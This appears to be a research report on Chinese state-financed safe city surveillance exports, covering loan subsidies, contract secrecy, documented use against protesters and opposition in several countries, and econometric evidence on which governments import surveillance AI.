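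The Chinese state was still involved in Uganda's deal through Sinosure, its export credit insurer. According to Unwanted Witness, Huawei chose Sinosure to insure the loan for a premium of $9.2 million, almost 9% of the sum borrowed. The committee wanted Uganda to buy the insurance locally and renegotiate the price.

According to Greitens, China Eximbank was to provide 94% of the money for the Philippine plan, and the deal set targets of cutting crime by 15% and improving police response times by 25%. Philippine legislators were already objecting on privacy and cybersecurity grounds.

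### What a cheap loan is worth

Suppose a government borrows $100 million at 2% for 20 years. For the first five years it pays only interest, $2 million a year. It then repays the principal in 15 equal annual instalments of $6.67 million, plus 2% interest on whatever it still owes. The annual payment rises to $8.67 million in year six, then falls slowly to $6.8 million in year 20. Altogether the government pays back $126 million.

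A dollar due in 20 years costs the government less than a dollar due today. If it would otherwise have to borrow at 8%, it can value each future payment by dividing it by 1.08 once for each year until the payment is due. The principal repayments are then worth $38.8 million today and the interest payments $15.3 million, for a total of about $54 million. The government receives $100 million of equipment for a debt worth $54 million, so the loan contains a subsidy of about 46%.

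A formula gives the same answer. If *r* is the loan's interest rate, *d* the discount rate and *K* the present value of the principal repayments as a share of the loan, the subsidy is (1 − *r*/*d*) × (1 − *K*). Here the subsidy is (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.388), or 0.46. A lower interest rate increases the first factor, and a longer grace period or term increases the second.

The result depends heavily on what the government would pay to borrow elsewhere:

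| Discount rate | Value of repayments today | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $73 million | 27% |
| 8% | $54 million | 46% |
| 10% | $45 million | 55% |

Poor countries with bad credit therefore gain most from a state loan. Published subsidy figures also depend on the discount rate used. AidData calculates a subsidy of 52% for Nigeria's loan and 56% for Mauritius's, which is consistent with a discount rate of about 10%. At 8%, both subsidies would fall to between 43% and 48%.

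A rival vendor without state credit would have to sell the same $100 million system for about $54 million to match the offer. If the state bank covers only 85% of the price, as in Nigeria, and the buyer pays the rest upfront, the rival would have to charge $61 million. Few companies can cut their prices by that much. The rival could instead offer a smaller system or persuade its own government to lend on similar terms.

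The cheap loan also lets the vendor overcharge. A buyer who could get a system for $54 million in cash would be no worse off paying $100 million with the loan. The vendor could therefore charge up to 85% more than its rival before the buyer lost money, and a markup near that limit would give the vendor most of the subsidy. An open tender could reveal such a markup, but the tied loan limits who can bid, and governments often skip the tender. Mauritius did so under a clause in its procurement law that lets the prime minister exempt purchases for national security.

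### Why governments buy

Uganda's official reason for installing cameras was crime. President Museveni ordered them after gunmen killed several prominent people, including the MP Ibrahim Abiriga and the senior police officer Felix Kaweesa. In Nigeria, the government wanted to watch for attacks by Boko Haram, the Islamist insurgent group.

Ministers also promised savings. Obiga Kania, Uganda's junior interior minister, said the cameras would cut the cost of investigating a case from 5 million shillings to 2 million and save 200 billion shillings a year, PML Daily reported. But at the 100,000 cases a year he mentioned, the saving would be 300 billion shillings, and the investigations would still cost 200 billion. Nobody seems to have checked the claim before the vote. Okot complained that the crime figures in the committee's report stopped at 2015, and another member asked that, before the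 country borrowed for more cameras, there be a report on what the installed ones had achieved.

Prestige came up in the same debate, though it is harder to measure. Annet Nyakecho, an MP who supported the loan, recalled seeing street cameras abroad and wondering, "What is wrong with Uganda?" Vendors appeal to this feeling. Huawei's *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven* promised a system that would "bring the digital world to every corner of the island" and described Huawei as the only vendor able to combine policing, surveillance, traffic and cloud computing.

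Buying from a single vendor whose offer includes a loan is also quick, because the ministry doesn't have to find a lender, run a tender or hire separate firms to make the parts work together. The project may slow down later, as the delays in Mauritius show, but a quick start appeals to a minister who has to respond promptly to a murder.

### What the public cannot see

Confidentiality clauses keep the terms of many Chinese loans secret. AidData's *Is Beijing a predatory lender?* quotes one, from China Eximbank's loan for Uganda's Entebbe airport, that obliges the borrower to keep secret "all the terms, conditions and the standard of fees". It also cites *How China Lends*, a study of Chinese loan contracts, which found that such clauses bind the borrower but not the lender. A government that answers a question in parliament about a loan's terms may therefore breach the loan agreement.

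In Mauritius, the police told the National Audit Office that they could not hand over their leases with Mauritius Telecom because both sides had promised not to disclose them. The auditors saw only extracts. The constitution gives the Director of Audit access to all records relating to the public accounts, and the office called the constitutionality of the confidentiality clauses "questionable", according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project*. MPs had little more success, partly because Mauritius Telecom, as a private company, was not subject to parliamentary scrutiny.

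The secrecy also left it unclear who held the camera data, which a published contract could have settled. Police officers told a Mauritian court that Mauritius Telecom held the data, although the government had said the police would have custody. Mauritius Telecom then said the data was at the Government Online Centre, a public body.

Uganda classified its terms. The parliamentary committee reported that the loan met only half of its guidelines, because "the biggest part of it is classified" and members could check only what they were allowed to see. MPs later told Unwanted Witness that parliament never had access to the agreement with Huawei.

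Nigeria's finance ministry said it had no detailed records of the local contractors on the ZTE project, according to Nigeria Housing Market's *Federal Government Faces Transparency Questions Over $460m Abuja CCTV Contract*. The Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project, a Nigerian civic organisation, had gone to court to obtain the records. A parliamentary committee investigated the project in 2016, but the allAfrica column *The $470 Million Abuja CCTV Scandal* says no report came out.

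Borrowing governments can still disclose much about their loans if they choose to. Nigeria's Debt Management Office published the size, dates and repayments of the country's Eximbank loan. It also issued a press release, *Facts About Chinese Loans to Nigeria* (2020), in response to public concern about Chinese lending. Researchers can use such figures to calculate the subsidy, but they need the commercial contract to learn whether the equipment was overpriced.

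### Exported model or local demand

Researchers disagree about why China finances these sales. Some see Chinese technology companies as instruments for spreading authoritarian development, while others see them as businesses selling African governments what they want (Wu, 2025, *Exporting the China Model?*).

The first group can point to the state's role in the trade. CSIS describes smart city technology as part of China's security diplomacy in Africa. L'Express quotes Feldstein as saying that Huawei pitches directly to national security agencies, while Eximbank appears to make the deal more attractive with subsidised loans. China and the Philippines signed their safe city agreement, along with 28 others, during President Xi Jinping's visit in 2018.

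Gagliardone finds little proof that China tries to impose a blueprint. Chinese lenders and companies have mostly adapted to what African governments asked for, and have supported democracies such as Ghana as well as authoritarian states. Ethiopia's government was assembling its own system from any supplier willing to sell. It received almost half of the verified Chinese communications loans to Africa between 2000 and 2016, but it also got surveillance training from the United States and bought spyware from European companies.

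Greitens gives weight to both supply and demand. So does Jili in the Atlantic Council's *Africa’s Demand for and Adoption of Chinese Surveillance Technology* (2023), although he emphasizes demand more. He argues that African officials seek out the systems because they are available and affordable and seem to solve urgent problems. He also says that nobody can establish how closely Beijing coordinates with the companies, but that Chinese state loans and aid clearly encourage governments to buy.

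The contracts support this mixed view. Their known terms cover who supplies the equipment and how the buyer repays the loan, but not how the police must use the system. This is weak evidence against the idea that the exports spread a political model, because so many terms are secret. Uganda's government wanted its system enough to borrow at commercial rates, which is better evidence of demand. In Mauritius, the vendor increased demand by turning an upgrade of police cameras into a 20-year commitment. Ending the subsidised loans would therefore probably make systems smaller or delay them, but some governments would still buy them.

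The trade can be harmful even where there is local demand, because the demand comes from officials rather than the people under surveillance. Gagliardone points out that Chinese loans have consistently strengthened governments rather than private companies or civil society, even where the lender had no political aim. Jili warns against romanticising African choice, because governments acquire and use these systems without public consent or strong accountability.

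## How the systems have been used against journalists, protesters and opposition

Governments have used safe city systems, and other technology from the same vendors, against their critics. Police have identified protesters from camera footage. An intelligence agency has watched feeds that its government said were for the police. Vendor staff have allegedly helped officers break into phones, and one government has linked an identity database to food and health benefits. Phone interception and identity databases work without street cameras, so an export rule limited to cameras and face recognition would not apply to them.

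### Identifying protesters from camera footage

Ugandan police have openly said that they used cameras to find people after a protest. On 18 November 2020, two months before a general election, security forces arrested the presidential candidate Robert Kyagulanyi, a singer better known as Bobi Wine, as he prepared to hold a rally. They said he had broken Covid-19 rules. Protests broke out, and 54 people died in the crackdown, according to Human Rights Watch's *One Year Later, No Justice for Victims of Uganda’s Lethal Clampdown* (2021).

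The next day, the police promised to trace rioters from camera recordings, as Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020) reported. By 22 November they had arrested 836 people and charged 362. New Vision's *Over 800 held as police intensifies hunt for rioters* quotes the police spokesman, Fred Enanga, as saying that detectives were using public and private cameras, "licence plate readers and facial recognition" to look for "protesters and looters". The police also confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped them find some of the suspects, according to Yahoo's *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020).

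It is unclear how many of the arrests depended on the cameras. The Independent's *Forty captured on CCTV cameras arrested for attacks on police officers* reported that security teams had traced 40 people from footage when total arrests stood at at least 577. That is about 7%, though detectives may have found more people later. The Observer's *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020) attributed more than 1,000 arrests to Huawei's face recognition, but the police credited the cameras with only some of them.

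The police accused some of the 40 of serious violence. One man, Benson Kasozi, had allegedly attacked the commander of a police post with a hammer, and looking for him was ordinary police work. But Enanga's description also covered people who had only protested, and no court oversaw the searches. The police announced no similar search for the officers who had fired on civilians. Daily Monitor's *Govt probe report on November riots leaks* describes a leaked report by the head of criminal investigations, which found that only 11 of the dead were rioters and that stray bullets had hit 42. When journalists asked Enanga whether the police had arrested any of the shooters, he would not say.

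Enanga had denied in August 2019 that the police used Huawei's technology to monitor opposition figures, according to Fierce Sensors' *Uganda confirms its use of Huawei facial recognition technology*. Searching for rioters does not strictly contradict that denial, but these protesters had come out to support an opposition candidate. The police also want to make such searches easier. At the launch of the command centre, the police chief told President Museveni that the force planned to link its cameras to tax, identity and immigration records, according to Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda*.

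Myanmar's elected government, led by Aung San Suu Kyi, began using 335 Huawei cameras in the capital, Naypyidaw, on 14 December 2020. Seven weeks later the army seized power in a coup and took over the system. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar* (2021) warned that the junta could now recognise faces and number plates automatically. This was a warning about what the junta could do, not a report of an arrest. An export check that looks only at the buyer's record on the day of the sale does not account for a later change of government.

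The junta then extended the network. In July 2022, Reuters' *Myanmar's junta rolls out Chinese camera surveillance systems in more cities* reported new projects in at least five cities, in addition to five where the previous government had installed or planned systems. Three anonymous people involved in the projects feared that the junta would use the cameras against activists, but they had no evidence of its intentions. Nyi Thuta, an army captain who had defected, described control rooms in Naypyidaw staffed by soldiers. Hikvision said it had not sold face recognition technology into Myanmar. That could be true even where its cameras are used to recognise faces, because the local contractors sometimes used cheaper software from local and regional companies.

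Later claims are stronger but less detailed. *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism*, a Fulcrum article by the researcher Su Mon Thazin Aung, says that authorities have arrested protesters since 2021 after matching faces in camera footage, but it gives no names, dates or places. The campaign group Human Rights Myanmar makes the same claim.

The best-documented arrests in Myanmar came from checkpoints and hotels. In March 2024 the military introduced the Person Scrutinisation and Monitoring System, which officials use to check travellers against national records. The military said the system led to the arrest of 1,657 "fugitives" between 7 March and 21 May 2025, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar*. EU SEE's *Myanmar Intensifies Digital Repression Infrastructure* reported that in September 2025 police and soldiers in Bagan used the system to check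 hotel guest lists and arrested nurses and teachers from the Civil Disobedience Movement, the strike against the coup.

Myanmar's military attributes the 1,657 arrests to matching images. But Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* cites sources who said officials were checking personal details against the database by hand. Reports disagree about whether the system came from Huawei or Russia. The arrests show how dangerous a searchable population register can be, but they do not prove that street cameras found anyone.

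In Kenya, the evidence points more to phones than to police cameras. Young Kenyans protested against a tax bill in June 2024, and some broke into parliament on 25 June. President Ruto withdrew the bill the next day, but plain-clothes officers kept abducting suspected organisers for months. Human Rights Watch's *Kenya* (2024) reports that a 32-year-old man said police had shown him pictures from parliament's cameras, which they had used to track him and others. When Kenya's human rights commission asked for footage to investigate killings at the same protest, parliament said the cameras had malfunctioned. Ruto denied knowing of any abductions.

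Those cameras belonged to parliament. The police had their own Huawei cameras at most intersections in central Nairobi, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2019). Andrews Kipchumba Limo, a technical officer at the police command centre, told an inquest that about 20% of the central cameras were working during the 2024 protests. Construction of an expressway had destroyed the fibre-optic cables, and the maintenance contract had ended in 2019. Limo said the police had no footage of the protests (Gitonga, 2026, *Key CCTV cameras were offline when Rex Masai was killed*).

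Limo's testimony makes it unlikely that the Huawei network led to many arrests. But the police have an interest in saying that they hold no footage, because the inquest concerns Rex Masai, a 29-year-old man who was shot on a street where the police camera was offline. Limo denied that anyone had switched the cameras off on purpose. Even a broken network can be more likely to film a marcher than a killing, because a marcher passes many cameras. If a fifth of the cameras work and the faults are random, a marcher who passes ten cameras has an 89% chance of passing a working one, but a shooting in front of a single camera has only a 20% chance of being filmed.

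Kenyan activists mostly suspect their phone company. Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025) reports that they believe Safaricom, one of the country's biggest telecommunications companies, let secret police units track them. Safaricom told Amnesty that it shares customer data only lawfully and that its systems cannot track a subscriber's live location.

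In Serbia, opponents of President Aleksandar Vučić accuse the police of leaking protest video to friendly media, which then publish the participants' identities. CBS News' *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse* reports that the police deny abusing Belgrade's Huawei system in this way. Vučić has boasted that the police can count "each head" at an opposition rally, which software can do without identifying anyone.

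### Police feeds that reached an intelligence agency

In 2011, Ecuador began installing ECU-911, a national emergency and camera system built by CEIEC and Huawei. The government said the cameras sent footage to the police, who reviewed it manually. *Made in China, Exported to the World* (Mozur, Kessel and Chan, 2019) found that the footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had followed, intimidated and attacked political opponents under the previous president, Rafael Correa.

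The three New York Times reporters got their best evidence by accident, during an interview in the agency's unmarked bunker. One of them turned what he thought was a dimmer switch, and a frosted window became clear, revealing agents watching the police feeds, according to The Verge. Journalists who cover surveillance rarely get to observe it directly. What the reporters saw proved that the agency had access to the cameras, but it did not show how the agency used them.

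The same month, President Lenín Moreno said that ECU-911 had been "perversely" used for espionage under the previous government, according to Global Voices' *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador* (2022). An admission from a president carries weight, but Moreno had fallen out with his predecessor, Correa, and had a reason to blame him. The newspaper had found the agency watching the feeds while Moreno was in office. Huawei said it was not responsible for how governments use its technology, according to UNAM's *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador*.

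The system stayed in place after Guillermo Lasso succeeded Moreno in 2021. Almost a year later, no journalist had reported on how the new government used the cameras. Global Voices also cited a report by Access Now, a digital rights organisation, that criticised official secrecy about face recognition and the lack of laws to regulate surveillance. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China’s Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) describes a system that centralises information, remains opaque and has left the country dependent on China for technology and finance. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot easily check whether intelligence officers still watch the feeds.

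ECU-911 had too few cameras and staff to work well against crime, according to TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019). A shortage of staff matters less to an intelligence agency, which may want to follow only a few people. An intelligence agency can use the same equipment if someone connects another screen, so a vendor or licensing officer who approved a sale to an emergency service would not notice the new use without checking again after delivery. Venezuela, Bolivia and Angola bought copies of the system.

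### Vendor staff and phone interception

The most serious allegations against a vendor came in August 2019, when Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Huawei technicians had personally helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on opponents. The reporters reviewed classified police documents and interviewed more than a dozen senior security officials who worked with Huawei in African countries.

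In December 2018, two years before the protests over Bobi Wine's arrest, a six-man police unit in Uganda received a presidential order to read his encrypted messages, according to the officials. The unit was already listening to his phone calls but could not understand his team's coded slang. Its officers tried for days to get into his WhatsApp and Skype accounts with spyware, but failed. They then asked for help from Huawei technicians working in the same offices, who used the spyware to get in within two days.

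The officers found a WhatsApp group in which Wine's team was planning to bring 11 lawmakers on stage at a concert. Hundreds of police surrounded the venue and arrested dozens of organisers and guests. "They knew everything about the event and the speakers," Wine told the reporters.

As far as the investigation could establish, the spyware did not come from Huawei. Ugandan security services had received it in early 2017, before Huawei's safe city project got going. The newspaper at first implied that it was Pegasus, a product of the Israeli company NSO Group, then corrected this to "Pegasus-style" spyware without naming a maker. Five Israeli government technicians taught Ugandan officers to use it to read emails and texts, but not encrypted messages. Huawei's staff allegedly supplied the skill to make another company's product work. Controls on spyware would not cover that kind of help unless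 they included technical assistance.

The evidence for the Ugandan operation is good but indirect. The officials spoke anonymously, and one showed the reporters screenshots of the WhatsApp group. The screenshots support the claim that police got into the group, but not that Huawei was responsible. Internal police documents named the Huawei engineers. Wine could confirm that the police knew his plans, but not how they had learned them. Uganda's government confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with its police and intelligence agencies, but declined to comment on interception.

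In Zambia, the government targeted bloggers who ran Koswe ("The Rat"), a news site that criticised President Edgar Lungu. The government's Cybercrime Crack Squad was based at the telecom regulator's data centre. Two officials said about half of the 40 staff there worked for Huawei. In April 2019, Huawei staff allegedly got into the bloggers' Facebook pages and found their phone numbers. They then allegedly used another company's spyware to locate the phones and followed them on a live map while police closed in near the town of Solwezi. Officers seized one suspect's equipment as he was typing.

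Zambia's ruling party had already boasted on Facebook that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei have managed to track" and arrest four bloggers, as The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) reports. The party's spokesman, Antonio Mwanza, also told the Wall Street Journal on the record that the regulator worked with Huawei to find people who spread "fake news". These public statements make the evidence stronger for Zambia than for Uganda, although the technical details still come from anonymous officials.

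Huawei rejected all the allegations. It said its own investigation had found no such activity by its employees, and that it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for hacking. It also said it had never sold a safe city system in Zambia or done business with the Cybercrime Crack Squad. Both governments denied the report after publication, according to SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*. Zambia's denial is hard to reconcile with what its ruling party had posted four months earlier.

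The investigation found no evidence that Huawei executives in China had known of, directed or approved the operations, or that anyone had spied for Beijing. It also found nothing special about Huawei's network that made the operations possible. After the reporters briefed him, Feldstein said the findings suggested that Chinese companies were pushing "a specific kind of surveillance agenda" and not just making money. The evidence does not establish this, because technicians who wanted to please an important customer could have done the same without orders.

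Huawei's head office and the Chinese embassy were involved earlier, when Uganda was choosing its system. In 2017 an embassy official accompanied dozens of Ugandan police officers to Beijing and then to Huawei's headquarters. Ugandan officials said that Huawei executives recommended that they look at a surveillance system in Algeria, where the visitors discussed "hacking individuals in the opposition". Huawei denied ever selling a safe city system in Algeria. If the officials' account is right, senior staff promoted surveillance to a government that wanted to use it against opponents, but this does not show that they ordered a break-in.

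Press questions alone had some effect. Ugandan officials said Huawei's representatives stopped attending technical briefings after the newspaper sent the company questions. A vendor whose staff work inside a police unit can quickly withdraw their help, but it can do little about cameras the police already own and operate.

### Venezuela's fatherland card

A government can also use data to put pressure on people without following or arresting them. Venezuela's "fatherland card" (*carnet de la patria*) is a smart identity card that sends data about its holder to government servers. The government has increasingly linked it to the subsidised food, health care and other programmes that most Venezuelans depend on. In 2017 it hired ZTE to build the card's database and a mobile payment system, as part of a $70 million programme to strengthen national security. Reuters, which saw contracts for the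 deal, reported that a ZTE team worked inside the state telecommunications company that manages the data (reprinted in Taipei Times, 2018).

Caracas Chronicles' *Reuters Confirms the Carnet de la Patria Is Utterly Evil* (2018), a hostile commentary, lists income, property, medical history, benefits, social media presence and political party membership among the data the database holds. An official who can see party membership and food benefits in the same record could cut off an opponent's food without having that person followed. People who know this may avoid the opposition even if no official ever cuts anyone off.

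The contracts prove that ZTE built the database, but not that officials withheld food from anyone because of their politics. The evidence about the government's motive comes mainly from a named witness, Daquin, who said that officials who took an interest in China's identity card ten years earlier "were looking to have citizen control". Daquin told Reuters that after he raised concerns the following year, intelligence agents detained him, beat him and knocked out several of his teeth with a handgun. Government spokespeople had no comment on his account.

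The report prompted the US government to look into ZTE's role, according to Global Voices' *Venezuelans shudder at news of biometric ID deal with Chinese tech giant* (2018). Privacy International's *Venezuela hires Chinese telco ZTE to implement ID database* notes that the system also contained components from the American company Dell, which said it had no record of such a sale. A general-purpose server can pass through several resellers before it reaches a project like this one, so its manufacturer may not know where it went.

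### Do people stay away because they expect to be watched?

Lawyers and activists call it a "chilling effect" when people give up lawful activities, such as protesting or reporting, because they fear the consequences. If safe city systems have this effect, they can harm far more people than the police arrest. This harm is also harder to prove than an arrest, because it consists of marches people did not join and articles they did not write.

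Most of the evidence is testimony. Wakabi told CIVICUS that activists and journalists in the 11 African countries covered by the 2026 study were less willing to attend protests and often censored themselves, because they knew cameras could identify them. Civil society organisations also reported more anxiety among members. Roberts drew the same conclusion in an interview with Nyabiage. Both men know the countries well, but neither said how many people had stayed away or compared the countries with places that have no cameras.

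Testimony from Kenya shows why a comparison matters. Several young people told Human Rights Watch that they lived in fear after the 2024 protests. One had noticed the same two men following him, and another's friend hid for two weeks because a car kept stopping near him. Police had also threatened to kill former detainees if they protested again. These experiences are enough to explain their fear, even without cameras. Amnesty International's longer report on Kenya, *This fear, everyone is feeling it* (2025), takes its title from the same fear, but it covers technology-facilitated violence in general, including online harassment and disappearances.

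There is better evidence from Myanmar that people change their behaviour when they expect to be watched. A teacher in Yangon who had joined the strike against the coup told Frontier Myanmar about feeling "really anxious" because of checkpoints. The teacher paid a broker 70,000 kyat, about $16, to find out whether the new database recorded any link to the strike. It recorded none, and the teacher then travelled in peace. The existence of a market in such checks suggests that many others have the same fear, even though the system does not yet work as advertised. Fulcrum argues more generally that selective arrests produce "fear and self-restraint" long before the authorities have connected all their systems.

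Fear of surveillance cameras depends more on what people believe about them than on whether they work. Few protesters in Nairobi in 2024 could have known that four out of five police cameras in the city centre were offline, and an offline camera looks the same from the street as a working one. Publicity about the power of face recognition, including from its critics, may therefore frighten people more than the technology justifies.

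Surveillance does not always stop people from protesting. Kenyans continued to protest in 2025, after a year of abductions. In Belgrade, protesters climbed a pole and covered a camera lens with tape marked "censored". Bobi Wine changed phones often and borrowed devices from supporters. The cameras probably deter some people, but nobody knows how many. Interviews with activists may understate the effect, because people who gave up are harder to find, or overstate it when campaigners choose the most frightened witnesses. A survey could measure it better by asking residents of similar districts, with and without cameras, whether they had recently avoided a protest and why.

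### Ranking the cases by strength of proof

The table ranks the cases by strength of evidence, strongest first. Official admissions generally rank highest, followed by documents, named witnesses, anonymous officials and inference from what a system could do.

| Case | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda, protesters, 2020 | Official admission by the police spokesman | How many arrests came from face recognition |
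| Ecuador, ECU-911, 2019 | Official admission by the president, and reporters who saw agents watching | Moreno blamed only his predecessor's government |
| Zambia, bloggers, 2019 | Ruling party's post and named spokesman | Technical details come from anonymous officials, and the government later denied the story |
| Myanmar, checkpoints and hotels, 2025 | The military's own arrest figure | Role of face recognition, and who supplied the system |
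| Venezuela, fatherland card, 2017 | Contracts, with a named witness on motive | Whether officials withheld benefits for political reasons |
| Uganda, Bobi Wine's messages, 2018 | Anonymous officials, with screenshots and police documents | Whether Huawei staff broke in |
| Kenya, protesters at parliament, 2024 | One unnamed detainee | No link to the police's Huawei network |
| Serbia, leaked protest video | Accusation by government opponents | The police deny it |
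| Myanmar, street cameras, since 2021 | Inference from capability, and claims without details | No named person whom a camera led police to |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Zambian admission came from a political party rather than the police, but it was public, specific and made before any journalist asked. The Ugandan phone case might deserve a higher place because its sources took part in the operation and had documents. It ranks below Venezuela because readers have to trust anonymous officials for the central claim that Huawei's technicians did the work.

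The weakest claims rest on where governments put their cameras. Wakabi says that Mozambique has reportedly installed them in areas of strong political opposition. This is suspicious, but opposition areas can also have high crime rates, so the locations alone don't show why the cameras were put there.

Cases low in the ranking may still involve frequent or severe abuse, because the evidence is likely to be weakest in the countries where it is most dangerous to collect. Ugandan police talked freely about face recognition because they regarded the search for rioters as legitimate, and Zambia's ruling party was proud of catching the bloggers. Myanmar's junta, by contrast, announces little about its equipment, and most of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents, partner organisations and whistleblowers, according to Human Rights Myanmar.

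## Who imports the technology and whether repression rises afterwards

The cases from Uganda, Ecuador and Zambia show that governments have turned surveillance technology on their critics, but not how often this happens or whether those governments would have been just as repressive without it. Two studies covering many countries come closer to an answer. In one, four economists from MIT, Harvard and Oxford examined which governments buy surveillance AI, and when. In the other, two political scientists at the University of Southern California examined whether governments censor, monitor and arrest more people after receiving Huawei equipment.

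### Collecting the deals

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (April 2025 version), economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to list every international sale of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. They started from 1,300 sources cited in Steven Feldstein's 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American policy institute. Only 313 described an actual deal. The team then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in the report, and added 2,878 surveillance AI firms from a financial database. Software picked out likely deals, and research assistants checked them.

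They found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China accounted for 250 and the United States for 215. China also led in deals labelled "smart city", with 158, followed by Germany with 124. Chinese firms sold to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, and American firms to 57.

The list covers more than safe city systems. Alongside Huawei's safe city project in Laos, it includes security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug traffickers' assets, and sales to private companies. A national camera network and the equipment for a single bridge each count as one deal. The team knew the price of only about 5% of deals. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese sales and $21.5 million for others, so there is no sign that Chinese deals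 were unusually large or small.

### China's export advantage

China exports a great deal of almost everything, so a high count of AI deals could simply reflect its size as a trader. Beraja and his co-authors therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of goods related to other advanced technologies, such as robotics, drones and genomics. For every exporter, importer and technology, they recorded a 1 if the exporter had sold that technology to the importer and a 0 if it had not. They then estimated this equation:

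Tradeᵢⱼₛ = β₀ + β₁Chinaᵢ + β₂AIₛ + β₃(Chinaᵢ × AIₛ) + Xᵢⱼ + uᵢⱼₛ

Here *i* is the exporter, *j* the importer and *s* the technology. "China" equals 1 if the exporter is China, and "AI" equals 1 if the technology is surveillance AI. *X* stands for controls such as the size of the two economies and the distance between them, and *u* for everything the equation leaves out. The interaction term in brackets equals 1 only when China is exporting surveillance AI. Its coefficient β₃ measures how far China departs from the usual relationship between AI exports and other advanced exports.

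For exporters other than China, a sale of surveillance AI to a given country is 35.6 percentage points less likely than a sale of another advanced technology (β₂ = −0.356). For China, it is 11.8 points more likely (β₂ + β₃ = −0.356 + 0.474). The paper describes 47.4 points as the gap between China's AI exports and its other advanced exports, but in the paper's equation that number is the difference between China's gap and other exporters' gap.

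The estimate's standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved it, is only 0.030. The advantage falls to 0.383 when the comparison covers only smart city deals and rises slightly, to 0.494, without American exports. The United States comes second among exporters, more than ten points behind. Beraja and colleagues trace part of China's lead to Chinese police contracts, which give firms revenue and street footage for training their software. In earlier research they had found that firms became more likely to export after winning such contracts.

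### Which governments buy from China

The team classified buyers with the Polity index, which rates countries from −10 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic), and counted those scoring below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies. It then looked at Chinese exports alone and replaced "China" in the equation with "autocracy or weak democracy". The interaction coefficient was 0.222, which means that China's surveillance AI exports were 22 percentage points more tilted towards these governments than its other advanced exports were. The same coefficient for American exports was −0.015, or about zero.

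The standard error is 10.3 points, so the Chinese tilt could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. The evidence that China differs from the United States is stronger. When the team put both exporters in one regression, the Chinese tilt exceeded the American one by 32 points, with the same standard error.

Mature democracies are richer and import more surveillance AI in total, averaging 18.2 deals per country, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Only imports from China show the opposite pattern, with 2.2 deals per autocracy or weak democracy and 1.6 per mature democracy. American firms made 0.8 deals per autocracy or weak democracy and 2.4 per mature democracy.

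Market size predicts Chinese sales about as well as politics does. The team ran the same regression for 167 other characteristics of the importing country, splitting countries at the median of each. The coefficient was 0.290 for large energy producers, 0.237 for countries with a large labour force and 0.215 for populous countries. Total Chinese aid to a country had almost no effect. This is compatible with the subsidised loans behind many safe city contracts, because a country's total aid is a poor indicator of whether a Chinese bank financed a particular camera system.

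American companies' voluntary limits on sales do not explain the difference between the two exporters. Three of the 23 American firms in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced such limits, the first in 2018. Before then, American exports clearly favoured mature democracies, with a coefficient of −0.230. That tendency nearly disappears over the whole period, so there is no sign that the three companies' policies shifted overall American sales away from autocracies.

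### Purchases in years of unrest

If governments buy Chinese surveillance AI to control their opponents, they should buy more of it when people are protesting. To test this, the team followed each autocracy and weak democracy from year to year:

Buyⱼₜ = β₀ + Σₕ βₕUnrestⱼₕ + αₜ + γⱼ + uⱼₜ

"Buy" equals 1 if country *j* made at least one deal for Chinese surveillance AI in year *t*. The sum covers unrest in the same year and in the two years on either side. The term γ removes lasting differences between countries, and α removes changes that affected all of them in a given year, so the regression compares each country with itself in calmer and more turbulent years.

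A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest made a purchase in the same year 7.3 to 9.7 percentage points more likely. The lowest estimate, from the regression without extra controls, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the others just pass it. For smart city deals, the increase was smaller, at 4.0 to 5.6 points. Purchases did not rise in the years before or after the unrest, and mature democracies showed no such pattern.

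The measure of unrest is loose. It covers 18.4 million events from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and includes sanctions, investigations, threats and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. The timing is also hard to interpret. A camera network can take years to arrange, so a government that signs a deal during unrest may have planned it long before and then hurried to finish it. In Mauritius, two years passed between Huawei's first bid and the contract.

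It is also uncertain whether the link between unrest and AI imports is specific to Chinese AI. The team reports no clear link for American AI, but its estimates range from 11.0 to 23.6 points, higher than those for Chinese AI, with standard errors of about 14 to 15 points. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether governments turn to American suppliers during unrest.

These governments' imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to their imports of surveillance AI, while Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction did not change. This makes it less likely that the AI deals were just part of a general increase in Chinese business, and some governments appear to have been acquiring several means of coercion at once.

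### Elections and regime change

Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, elections got worse in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in these purchases was associated with a fall of 0.53 to 0.70 in an index of election quality between the mid-2000s and about 2020. The index covers whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased, whether the vote was peaceful and whether monitors were present.

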